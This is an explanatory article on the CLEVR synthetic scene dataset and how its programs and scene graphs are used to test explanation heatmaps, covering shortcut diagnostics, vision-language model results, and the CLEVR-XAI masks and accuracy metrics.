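# CLEVR as a test of explanation methods: what synthetic scenes with known rules can and cannot verify

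## Why explanations are tested on generated scenes, and what CLEVR contains

CLEVR is a set of 100,000 computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface, with almost a million English questions about them. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a diagnostic test for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about images. A program laid out every scene and computed every answer, so the dataset includes a full record of what each image contains and of the steps that lead from the image to the answer.

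Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have since put that record to a second use. Their field tries to find out why a trained neural network gave a particular output. The network turns an image into an answer through a long chain of arithmetic, using numerical settings adjusted during training, but does not produce reasons for it. XAI methods supply a reason afterwards. For images, this is often a heatmap, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the output. If the high scores lie on a dog, the heatmap implies that the network answered "dog" because of those pixels. This may be false, and it is very hard to check on an ordinary photograph.

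### The trouble with photographs

The label on a photograph records what the picture shows, but not which pixels a given network used. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) call the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" on real-world data because it depends on the particular network's internal logic, which nobody knows in advance.

One way round this is to ask people whether the heatmap looks right, but they tend to judge it by what they expect to see. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a network trained to find tumours in X-ray images, where every image with a tumour also happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The network will learn to rely on the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is then correct, but a user who expects to see the tumour will rate it poorly, and would presumably approve of one that wrongly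 highlighted the tumour.

The cross in this example is a confounder, a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of the rule that defines the class. "Tumour if there is a cross" is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on the data at hand but differs from the defining rule.

A more systematic check scores the heatmap against the outline of an object. Annotators draw a box around the dog, and the heatmap does well if its high scores fall inside. In a variant called the pointing game, only the single highest-scoring pixel counts. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that a dummy method that always picks the centre of the image does well at this game. They also criticise the assumption behind the approach, that the classifier relied on the object. Image classifiers have failed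 to recognise a cow on a beach, away from the usual grass, and have reported a "herd of sheep" in a picture of lush hills with no sheep in it. A correct heatmap for the second mistake would highlight the landscape, since there is no animal to draw a box around.

Perturbation tests don't need annotators. The tester alters the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, or blanks out the rest of the image, and measures how the network's confidence changes. The altered images may look unlike anything in the training data, as Arras and colleagues note, so the network's output on them may be unreliable. Domeniconi and colleagues exposed a cruder weakness with a fake heatmap that had the value 0.5 at every pixel, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. It contains no information about any network. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the fake scored about as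 well as real methods on Average Drop, a widely used perturbation test, and on a composite score that includes it. Another perturbation test, ROAD, did give the fake a low score. Some of these tests are clearly better than others, but ranking them requires an outside standard, so Domeniconi and colleagues had to generate a dataset to provide one.

### Writing the rule first

CLEVR is pronounced "clever" in homage to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was reacting to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the visual question answering (VQA) systems of their day had found similar cues. A system may answer "What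 covers the ground?" correctly without using the picture, because people who write questions about photographs tend to ask this one when there is snow.

The remedy is to write the rule first and generate the data from it. This provides ground truth in the strict sense, meaning information known to be correct because the dataset's generator put it there. Amiri, Weber and colleagues did this for tables of numbers in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. Their smallest dataset holds 54 loan applications, and a fixed equation determines whether each one is accepted, based on job condition, credit score and debt payments relative to income. They could then compare the output of LIME, a popular explanation method, with the equation.

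For images, the generator can also make the background uninformative. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted geometric shapes onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and drew the backgrounds for all six classes of shape from the same pool, so that no background hinted at a class. In CLEVR, the surface under the objects is the same in every image, so Arras and colleagues conclude that the relevant information must lie on the objects. They also see an advantage in CLEVR's questions, because changing the question changes which of the several objects in an image matter, while the pixels stay the same. A photograph in a classification dataset usually has only one relevant object, so a method that highlights whatever stands out will look good.

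### Objects, scenes and scene graphs

Every CLEVR object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), one of two sizes (small, large), one of two materials (shiny "metal", matte "rubber") and one of eight colours (gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan, yellow). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. Each scene contains between three and ten objects.

CLEVR defines four spatial relations between objects: left, right, in front and behind. In everyday speech these words depend on viewpoint and context, and Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that respected such usage, so they defined the relations geometrically. The camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground, gives a direction *d*. Object *b* is behind object *a* if it lies further along that direction, meaning *d* · (*p_b* − *p_a*) > 0, where *p_a* and *p_b* are the objects' positions on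 the ground. The other three relations work the same way with their own directions. CLEVR also has a non-spatial relation, which holds between two objects that share an attribute value, such as the same colour.

CLEVR's scene graph records every object in an image, with its attributes, position and relations to the others. The generator samples the scene graph at random before the image is made, subject to a few conditions. No two objects may intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and the centres of any two must be at least a small distance apart in the image, both horizontally and vertically, so that "left of" is rarely ambiguous. The generator also shifts the camera and lights slightly at random, and then the 3D program Blender renders the image. No annotator has to identify what the image contains, because the scene graph already records it. A researcher can also give a question-answering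 system the scene graph instead of the image, which provides what Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

This exactness has kept the generator in use. *CVT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models handle changes of viewpoint, uses CLEVR's rendering pipeline for 100 new scenes because it supplies exact geometry. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses the scene graph as the answer key for detecting false statements about an image. A question built on an exact scene record can still be a bad one, so *CVT-Bench* leaves out of its questions any object that a viewer cannot reliably identify, and *VLM-UQBench* removes items that an audit flagged, without changing any CLEVR label.

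### From a question to its answer

Each question in CLEVR has two forms. One is an English sentence. The other is a functional program, the sequence of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. The available operations are few:

- `scene` returns all the objects.
- The filter functions keep the objects with a given size, colour, material or shape.
- `unique` takes a set with exactly one member and returns that member.
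- `relate` returns everything that stands in a given spatial relation to an object, and the same-attribute functions return everything that shares a given attribute with it.
- The query functions read off one attribute of one object.
- `count` returns the size of a set, and `exist` returns whether it has any members.
- AND and OR take the intersection and the union of two sets.
- The comparison functions compare two numbers or two attribute values.

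Take an invented scene of five objects. The last two columns give each object's position along the "right" and "behind" directions.

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Right | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | metal | cube | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | small | yellow | rubber | sphere | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | large | yellow | metal | cylinder | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | small | cyan | rubber | cube | 2 | 0 |
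| 5 | small | green | metal | sphere | 3 | 3 |

Johnson and colleagues give the sample question "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" Its program runs as follows on the invented scene.

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | `filter_color` (yellow) | objects 2, 3 |
| 3 | `filter_shape` (sphere) | object 2 |
| 4 | `unique` | object 2, now a single object and no longer a set |
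| 5 | `relate` (right) | objects 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | `filter_shape` (cube) | object 4 |
| 7 | `unique` | object 4, as a single object |
| 8 | `query_color` | cyan |

The answer is cyan. To reach it, the program selects two objects, the yellow sphere and the cyan cube. Later researchers use these selections to mark the pixels of the relevant objects and compare a heatmap with the marks.

This program is a chain in which each step feeds the next, but other programs branch. Another sample question asks how many cylinders are both in front of the small thing and to the left of the green object. Its program runs one chain for the small thing and one for the green object, intersects the two resulting sets, filters for cylinders and counts them. That program fails on the invented scene because there are three small things and `unique` accepts only one.

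### How the generator picks its questions

The generator rejects questions that fail in this way as ill-posed. The sample question would be ill-posed if the red cube stood at the far right of the scene, because two cubes would then be to the right of the yellow sphere.

The generator also tries to avoid degenerate questions, which have a clear answer but include a reference that isn't needed to find it. If the red cube were removed, for example, "the cube" could only mean the cyan one, and mentioning the yellow sphere would be unnecessary. This matters for testing explanations because the program would still refer to the sphere, so a researcher who used the program to identify the relevant objects would wrongly include it.

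The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one template for the program and, on average, four templates for the English sentence. For example, "How many <C> <M> things are there?" has a slot for a colour and a slot for a material. If the colour is "red" and the material is left blank, the question becomes "How many red things are there?", and the unused filter drops out of the program. The researchers wrote one or two sentence templates per family by hand and paid crowdworkers to rephrase them. Synonyms add variety, so a "large metal cube" may appear as a "big shiny block".

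Templates can have up to 19 slots, and most ways of filling them give ill-posed or degenerate questions, so trying combinations at random would take far too long. The generator instead fills in each template piece by piece, checking the scene graph at each step. If the scene has no sphere, for example, it immediately rules out every question about what lies to the right of the sphere.

A last filter evens out the answers. If "yes" were the usual answer within a family, a system could score well on wording alone, so the generator rejects questions whose answers have become too common. Justin Johnson, the first author, posted a draft of the question generator on GitHub as jcjohnson, though the released code may differ. The draft drops a question once its answer is more than 10 percent ahead of the second most frequent answer for that template, or above five times the median count. Where a step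 combines a relation with a filter, the draft deliberately allows up to about a tenth of the options it considers to be ones in which the relation excludes nothing, as in the scene without the red cube. If the final code kept that setting, CLEVR has some idle references, but fewer than random sampling would give.

CLEVR contains 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. About 36 percent ask for an attribute of one object, 24 percent ask for a count, 16 percent compare an attribute of two objects, 13 percent ask whether something exists and 8 percent compare two numbers. The 28 possible answers are eight colours, three shapes, two sizes, two materials, yes, no, and the numbers from zero to ten.

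CLEVR has 70,000 training images, 15,000 validation images and 15,000 test images. The project page, *CLEVR* (2017), provides scene graphs and programs for only the training and validation images, along with code for generating new images. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) place CLEVR among the benchmarks whose controlled construction exposes shortcuts. They add that such benchmarks rely on fixed public test sets and have no safeguard against models that trained on much of the web. Newly generated scenes partly address this problem, so the code has become more useful over time.

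### The rule of the data and the rule of the model

CLEVR's labelling rule is the functional program, which the generator used to assign the correct answer. Training usually uses images, questions and answers, but not programs, and adjusts the network until its answers are right. The rule the trained network follows is its learned rule, which may not match the program. In the invented scene, a network that picks the rightmost cube and ignores the yellow sphere also answers cyan. A simpler rule gets this question right even though the question is neither ill-posed nor degenerate. This happens often enough in CLEVR that Johnson and colleagues measured it.

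A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output, whether or not the model reasoned well. For the rightmost-cube network, a faithful heatmap highlights the cubes and not the yellow sphere. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction. They argue that explanation methods must be judged against the second kind, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. CLEVR's records provide ground truth only about how the data was generated.

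Sources disagree about how far ground truth derived from the data can stand in for what a model actually computes. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that pairs synthetic data with hand-built networks, takes the strictest position. It holds that such ground truth is trustworthy only in that pairing, because many different models can fit the same data equally well (the Rashomon effect). *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives a similar warning, using images as an example of an input large enough to allow many models and therefore many correct explanations. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) is more permissive. It accepts synthetic data as a test of faithfulness if the data encode exactly one rationale, and treats agreement with human annotations as a test of plausibility only.

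Domeniconi and colleagues accept weaker evidence than a hand-built network would provide. The backgrounds in their dataset carry no information about the class, and their networks reach about 99 percent accuracy on backgrounds that were absent from training, so they consider it reasonable to assume that the networks decide by the shape. That seems fair for a picture with one shape, but it applies only partly to CLEVR. An uninformative background and high accuracy make it likely that a network relies on the objects, but a CLEVR scene has up to ten of them, and the rightmost-cube network relies on objects too. Its accuracy would be noticeably lower only if the test contained enough scenes in which the rightmost cube is the wrong one.

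So a heatmap may disagree with CLEVR's program because it misdescribes a network that follows the program, or because it correctly describes a network that follows something else. A match also does not prove that the heatmap describes the network correctly. A method that highlighted the objects named in the question without using the network would agree with the program on the sample question, even if the network had taken the rightmost cube. Anyone who compares an explanation with CLEVR's records therefore needs to ask whether the comparison tests the explanation, the model, or both.

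## The 2017 diagnostics: questions that a simpler rule also answers

Johnson and colleagues presented CLEVR at a computer vision conference in 2017, along with results from six question-answering systems typical of the time. The scores are now outdated, but the analysis has held up better. Because every question comes with a program, they could identify which questions a simpler rule would also answer, then check how the systems did on the rest.

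Two of the six systems did not use the image. The other four combined the question with features from a pretrained image network. Three of those received a single summary of the whole image. The fourth, referred to here as "the attention network", was generally the strongest. It received a 14 × 14 grid of regions and used spatial attention, which weights each region according to the question.

### Answers without the image

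CLEVR's programs all start from the objects in the scene, so a system that never receives the image can't follow them. Its score therefore shows how well the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. Two baselines worked without the image. The simpler one always gave the most common training answer for the type of question. The other was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, trained only on questions and answers.

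The LSTM did about as well as chance on questions about an attribute of one object: close to 50 percent for size and material, 33.3 percent for shape and 12.5 percent for colour. The generator had successfully balanced the answers to these questions. On existence questions, the LSTM reached 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. On counting questions it reached 42 percent, while always giving the most common answer scores 35 percent and picking at random from the eleven possible numbers scores about 9 percent.

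Johnson and colleagues suspect that the existence result comes from question length. Each extra filter makes a match less likely, so the answer is "no" more often for "large red cube" than for "red cube". The generator balances the answers within a question family, but questions in one family can have different numbers of filters, so length still helps predict the answer. For counting, the generator could only make the answers more even, since a scene has at most ten objects and a question usually concerns a few of them.

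Because of this bias, a correct answer does not always show that a system used the image. Two of the systems that received the image counted no better than the LSTM, and the attention network was correct only 52 percent of the time. When one of the weaker systems counts correctly, its answer may not depend on the image at all, and a heatmap over the image could not then explain it.

### The effective question

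Even a network that uses the image may not need every step of the program. To measure this, Johnson and colleagues defined the effective question as the smallest program one can make by deleting functions from the original without changing the answer on the same image.

Their worked example has three objects. From front to back, these are a small brown cube, a gray cylinder and a large brown cube. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and its program is:

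`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

The pruning procedure works from the innermost functions outwards. At each function that takes an object or a set of objects, it replaces the input with the whole `scene` and runs the shortened program. Many shortened programs would normally fail at `unique`, so the procedure has `unique` return its input set unchanged. It applies any function that takes a single object to each member of the set and pools the results.

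| Program | What it selects | Colours returned |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | the large cube, which is the only object behind the cylinder | brown |
| Without the inner `filter_shape` (cylinder) | objects behind any object are the large cube and the cylinder; the cube filter keeps the large cube | brown |
| Also without the inner `unique` | the same | brown |
| Also without `relate` (behind) | both cubes | brown |
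| Also without the outer `filter_shape` (cube) | all three objects | brown, gray |

The last deletion changes the result, so the procedure keeps the program from before that deletion, `query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, scene())))`. In English this is "What color is the cube?" The program now has four functions instead of seven and no longer includes the cylinder.

The original question is still not degenerate, because there are two cubes and "the cube" doesn't identify one of them on its own. The generator checks whether the reference is needed to identify the object, whereas the effective question depends on whether it is needed to get the answer. Here it isn't, because both cubes happen to be brown.

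The five-object scene from the previous section gives a similar example. "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" has a program of eight functions. Deleting the yellow filter, the sphere filter and the first `unique` leaves "What color is the cube to the right of something?" The red cube is the leftmost object in the scene, so only the cyan cube qualifies and the answer is still cyan. If the relation were deleted too, the red cube would also qualify, so the effective question has five functions.

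Johnson and colleagues then plotted accuracy on attribute questions against the number of functions in the program. Accuracy showed no clear relation to program length, although one would expect longer programs to mean harder questions. It fell for every system as the length of the effective question increased. They ran the same analysis separately on questions with a same-attribute relation ("the same size as the red cylinder"). Accuracy on these questions stayed flat or rose with the full length, and again fell with the effective length.

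The finding establishes that correct answers are weak evidence that a network carried out the steps that pruning removes, because it could skip those steps or get them wrong and still give the same answer. It doesn't establish that the networks had learned the shortened programs. The accuracy of a network that tries to carry out every step and sometimes makes a mistake would also depend on the number of steps that matter. If it confused the cylinder with the small cube in the example above, it would still answer "brown", because that step doesn't affect the result.

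### Half of the image instead of a relation

Pruning only finds simpler rules that consist of parts of the program. Johnson and colleagues also looked for a rule that replaces one of the program's functions. Their example question asks for the material of a purple cube "in front of the yellow metal sphere". Only one purple cube is in the bottom half of the image, so a system can find it without locating the sphere. They call this absolute spatial reasoning, because it uses an object's position in the image rather than its position relative to another object.

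To detect such questions, they modified the `relate` function to ignore the object it receives and return everything in the corresponding half of the image, such as the right half for "right" or the bottom half for "in front". If the program still gives the same answer, the question requires only absolute reasoning.

The question about the yellow sphere passes this test too, if the middle of the image lies at zero on the "right" axis. Objects 3, 4 and 5 are then in the right half, and the only cube among them is cyan. If all five objects are moved to the right until the red cube crosses the middle, the original program still returns cyan, because the objects keep their relative positions. But the right half now contains two cubes of different colours, so the simpler rule no longer gives a single answer.

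The attention network handled spatial relations less well than its scores first suggested. It scored 93 percent on attribute questions with a single spatial relation, compared with 78 percent when the relation was a shared attribute. But when the researchers took questions with chain-structured programs and removed those that absolute reasoning could answer, its accuracy on the remaining attribute questions was significantly lower. No system beat the LSTM that never received an image on the remaining counting questions, or the baseline that always gave the most common answer on the remaining existence questions.

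The researchers concluded that the systems had not learned what the spatial relations mean and relied on absolute position instead. Crowding may also explain part of the drop. The questions left after filtering may come from more crowded scenes, with several candidates in the same half of the image, which would be harder for any system. But crowding alone seems unlikely to bring image-based systems down to the level of text-only ones.

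### Swapped colours

Pruning and the half-image rule both use the dataset's existing questions. For a third check, called CLEVR-CoGenT, Johnson and colleagues made new data in which a shortcut works during training but not afterwards. It tests compositional generalisation, the ability to deal with new combinations of familiar attributes.

In Condition A, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap palettes. Spheres come in all eight colors in both conditions. The researchers trained the systems on Condition A only and tested them on both.

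Shape is a confounder for colour in Condition A. The labelling rule for a colour question uses only the object's colour, but a network can also use the shape to rule out half of the options. Both rules give the right answers in Condition A, but in Condition B the shape indicates the wrong four colours.

The attention network's results on cubes and cylinders were as follows.

| Question about a cube or cylinder | Tested on Condition A | Tested on Condition B |
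|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? | 85% | 51% |
| What material is it? | 90% | 81% |

Despite the fall of 34 percentage points on colour, every system named the colours of spheres about equally well in both conditions, so the new images were not harder in general. The attention network lost much less on material, and the other systems lost nothing. Neither condition ties material to shape, and although the networks had never seen a red metal cube in training, they had seen metal cubes and red metal objects. The losses are therefore concentrated where Condition A let a system infer colour from shape.

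Still, 51 percent is far above the 12.5 percent that guessing among eight colours would give. The network had evidently learned something about colour itself, but it also used shape as a shortcut for predicting colour. One could not tell this from its score of 85 percent in Condition A.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) evaluates a new training method on it. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report that accuracy on ordinary CLEVR is near its ceiling, but that moving from Condition A to Condition B still lowers accuracy substantially, though later methods have reduced the drop.

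### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Most current systems are vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text and can answer questions about almost any picture. They usually have no special training on CLEVR, and their results on CLEVR-type questions are very uneven.

*VLM-UQBench* includes 462 simple questions built from CLEVR scene graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on unaltered images and questions.

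| Model | Attribute (127 questions) | Counting (150) | Existence (129) | Relation (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.1 | 89.3 | 99.2 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.1 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.3 | 30.0 | 97.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4 | 64.0 | 94.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.2 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 21.4 |

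Existence questions are nearly solved and relation questions are not, but the more detailed results are less certain. The scorer used only the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. The cut-off could explain the implausible result that Qwen3.8-27B counts far worse than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since a long answer might not reach the number within 20 tokens. With only 56 relation questions, small differences in the relation scores mean little.

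Scores are higher on other simple questions. *Reason-RFT* (2025) reports that a Qwen2-VL model scored 98.6 percent on CLEVR-Math, a set of addition and subtraction problems about CLEVR scenes, before any training on these problems.

CLEVR's original counting questions are harder because their programs may contain relations, unions and intersections. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired these questions about the same scene and asked for the sum of the two counts, their difference or a comparison. They tested each model on the full question, on extracting the two counts from the image, and on solving the problem when given the true counts but no image.

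| Model | Full question | Both counts correct | Solved from true counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5% | 56.3% | 94.5% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 32.4% | 20.9% | 99.0% |

Oddly, Molmo2-O-7B answered more questions correctly than it could extract the counts for. Roughly seven in ten of its correct answers were to questions on which it had got at least one of the two counts wrong. One can calculate this share from the study's figure for how often the model failed the full question after passing both of the other tests. Part of the explanation is that a model that counts 5 and 2 where the truth is 4 and 2 will still pick the larger number correctly. Extraction was also a separate run, so the model may have arrived at different counts when it answered the full question. In either case, the correct answer doesn't show that the model had the correct intermediate results, which the program would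 have computed.

Simpler rules like those from 2017 also appear in recent work on other datasets. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) repeats the image-free test with three current open models on 13 tasks. Many of the scores that hold up without the image come from models that always give the same answer, where that answer is common in the data. Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, found that models that write out their reasoning invent visual details from the text of the question even when there is no image.

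*CueClash* (2026) found behaviour similar to absolute spatial reasoning in frontier models, using rendered scenes of simple shapes on a plane, much like CLEVR's. The models' judgements of three-dimensional relations stayed close to the two-dimensional layout of the image, where a lower object is usually nearer. The main results are for low reasoning effort, and higher effort narrowed the gap on one relation by 15 to 22 percentage points. For the frontier models, the study describes only behaviour, so it doesn't show what they compute internally.

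Higher scores on CLEVR-type questions would not settle that either, because a test can only distinguish between rules that give different answers on it. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model trained on generated grids of coloured shapes. A typical question asks how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In the training data, every red square was on the correct side, so the model could count red squares and ignore the circle. It scored 100 percent on such data. When new grids also had red squares on the wrong side, its score fell to 49 percent overall, and to 8 percent on questions with two reference objects that specified both colour and shape. It still scored 100 percent on questions without a spatial relation.

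CLEVR's generator avoids that regularity, but its definitions create another. The question about the yellow sphere is well-posed only if exactly one cube is to the right of the sphere. All other cubes are then further left, so the correct cube must be the rightmost one in the scene. The rightmost-cube network from the previous section therefore picks the correct cube for every well-posed question of this form. It also does so for longer chains, such as "the cube to the right of the sphere behind the cylinder", where it can ignore both the sphere and the cylinder.

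Neither of the 2017 checks detects this rule, because CLEVR has no function for "rightmost" and the cube may be in either half of the image. The checks therefore underestimate how many questions have a simpler solution. The attention network had apparently not fully learned the rule, since its accuracy on attribute questions dropped when absolute reasoning stopped working. A stronger network might learn it and score 100 percent on these questions. Counting questions would reveal that it was using the rule, because the number of cubes to the right of the sphere depends on where the sphere is.

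## CLEVR-XAI: turning question programs into a score for heatmaps

CLEVR's programs can show which questions a simpler rule would answer, and also which objects a question is about. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses those objects to score heatmaps. For each question, its creators marked the pixels of the relevant objects so that they could score a heatmap by how much of it falls on those pixels. *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) presented a first version with simple questions only. The same researchers then added complex questions and published the full benchmark in *Information Fusion* in 2022, with Arras as first author.

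In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article by his Berlin research institute, BIFOLD, Samek explained that the researchers know exactly what the model has to look at because they control both the image and the question. The grey background should get no relevance, the usual name for the scores in a heatmap. It is harder to decide which objects matter, and for complex questions the researchers ended up with several answers.

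### New images with a mask for each object

A CLEVR scene graph records where each object stands, but not which pixels it covers. Arras and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 new images with CLEVR's own pipeline and rendered each scene twice. For the second rendering, they switched off the lights and gave every object a different colour. The pixels of each colour form one object's segmentation mask. If a cube partly hides a sphere, the sphere's mask contains only the visible part.

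The network takes images of 128 × 128 pixels, while CLEVR's images measure 320 × 480, so the researchers shrank the images and masks in the same way. In the masks, they kept every pixel that an object touched, which makes the masks slightly wider than the objects. They had trained the network on the original CLEVR images. The CLEVR-XAI images come from the same generator, and the test does not alter them, which avoids the main weakness of perturbation tests.

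The 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", ask for the shape, colour, size or material of a single object and don't involve relations between objects. Their programs have 5.1 functions on average and at most six. The researchers generated one question of each type per image and discarded the few that were ill-posed. The 100,000 complex questions, ten per image, follow the full original CLEVR procedure, with spatial relations, comparisons and logical operators. Their programs have 11.1 functions on average and up to 24.

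### From the program to the mask

A ground-truth mask is the set of pixels belonging to the objects that the program marks as relevant to a question. A simple question has one such object, and the Single Object mask covers only that object's pixels.

A complex program can return many sets of objects on the way to its answer. Arras and colleagues defined three masks for such programs, from narrow to wide:

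- The Unique mask covers every object that a `unique` function returns. These are the objects that the question refers to individually, like "the yellow sphere".
- The Unique First-non-empty mask adds the last set of objects that the program produces before its answer. To find this set, one goes through the program backwards and stops at the first function that returned a non-empty set. If the program forks before that point, the search continues in both branches.
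- The Union mask covers every object that any function other than `scene` returned.

Simple and complex questions also have an All Objects mask, which is the same for every question about an image. This mask provides a weak check because it only tests whether the relevance lies on objects at all.

The researchers' main example is a question about objects the same size as a small brown sphere. The dataset's repository, *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), contains what appears to be the same example, with the question "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program for this question is as follows.

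| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | all objects |
| 2 | `filter_material` (metal) | all shiny objects, including a large purple cylinder |
| 3 | `filter_shape` (sphere) | the small brown sphere |
| 4 | `unique` | the small brown sphere, as a single object |
| 5 | `same_size` | a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small |
| 6 | `exist` | yes |

This gives four masks:

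| Mask | Objects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | the small brown sphere | step 4 |
| Unique First-non-empty | the sphere and the three other small objects | steps 4 and 5 |
| Union | the same four and the large purple cylinder | steps 2 to 5 |
| All Objects | every object in the scene | step 1 |

Any object in the All Objects mask but not in the Union mask must be large and matte, because the Union mask includes every small or shiny object. The example has no Single Object mask because only simple questions have one. "What color is the shiny sphere?" would be a simple question about the same image, and its Single Object mask would cover the brown sphere.

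### Why a complex question has no single correct mask

Arras and colleagues made several masks because they saw no single way to define which objects are relevant to a complex question. In their example, the Unique mask contains only the sphere, which leaves out necessary evidence because the answer "yes" depends on there being another small object. The Unique First-non-empty mask includes all three other small objects, although any one of them would be enough.

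The Union mask also includes the large purple cylinder, because the cylinder is shiny and the program happens to filter by material before shape. A person looking for the shiny sphere might check the cylinder too, but would have no reason to if they looked for spheres first. Swapping the two filters would not affect the answer, but the Union mask would then include all the spheres in the scene instead of all the shiny objects, and the large cylinder would drop out.

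Questions with the answer "no" are harder still. If the scene had no other small object, `same_size` would return an empty set. The backward search would continue to `unique` and mark only the sphere, even though confirming the answer would require checking every object. The researchers considered existence questions with the answer "no" ambiguous and left them out of their evaluation.

Some questions lack certain masks. In a second example from the study, one branch of the program starts by selecting the large objects and the other by selecting the green ones, and a union function joins the results. The joined set contains one big purple cube, which forms the Unique First-non-empty mask. The Union mask also covers another large cube and a small green cylinder. There is no Unique mask because the program never calls `unique`. *CLEVR-XAI* provides a Unique mask for 89,873 of the complex questions,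 and about a tenth have none. The other two masks are missing for only 214 questions, presumably because every function after `scene` returned an empty set, as with "Are there any red things?" in a scene without any.

*Unifying VXAI* requires synthetic data to encode exactly one rationale. The simple questions come close to meeting this condition, but the complex ones clearly don't. According to an online survey of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the central assumption in comparing explanations with a known rationale is that a model that answers correctly followed that rationale.

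That assumption is safer for simple questions too. A network that ignores the word "tiny" and looks for any cyan sphere will often still find the right object, so the mask covers what the network used. But the Unique mask for "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" includes the sphere, which the rightmost-cube network described earlier never uses.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

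Two scores compare a heatmap with a mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask:

`mass accuracy = R_within / R_total`

Here `R_within` is the sum of the relevance over all pixels in the mask, and `R_total` is the sum over the whole image.

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has *K* pixels, one takes the *K* pixels with the highest relevance and works out what share of them lies inside the mask:

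`rank accuracy = |P_topK ∩ GT| / |GT|`

`P_topK` is the set of the *K* highest-ranked pixels, `GT` is the mask, and the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the mask covers 10 of them. Inside the mask, seven pixels have a relevance of 5.5 each and three have 0.5 each, for a total of 40. Outside the mask, three pixels have 2 each and the other 87 share 4 equally, for a total of 10. The mass accuracy is 40/50 = 0.80. The ten highest-ranked pixels are the seven with 5.5 and the three with 2. Only the seven are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 7/10 = 0.70.

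A heatmap with the same relevance at every pixel would have a mass accuracy of 0.10 because the mask covers a tenth of the image. All its pixels tie in rank, but ten picked at random would include one from the mask on average, so its expected rank accuracy is also 0.10.

Outliers affect mass accuracy more than rank accuracy. If one of the pixels outside the mask had 52 units instead of 2, the total would rise from 50 to 100 and the mass accuracy would fall to 0.40, but the rank accuracy would still be 0.70. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy generally varied more between questions than rank accuracy, which they attribute to its sensitivity to a few pixels with very high values.

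They also wanted scores that don't require a heatmap to fill an object's outline, since a network may rely on only part of the object. Mass accuracy gives a perfect 1.0 to a heatmap with all its relevance on a single pixel of the object. Rank accuracy meets the aim less well, because a perfect score requires the top *K* pixels to match the mask exactly. It is closely related to intersection over union, a common measure of overlap that the researchers criticise for favouring a close fit. The two sets of pixels are the same size, so a rank accuracy of *r* corresponds to an intersection over union of *r*/(2 − *r*), or 0.54 in the example. If a network recognised cubes by their edges, a faithful heatmap could have a high mass accuracy and a mediocre rank accuracy.

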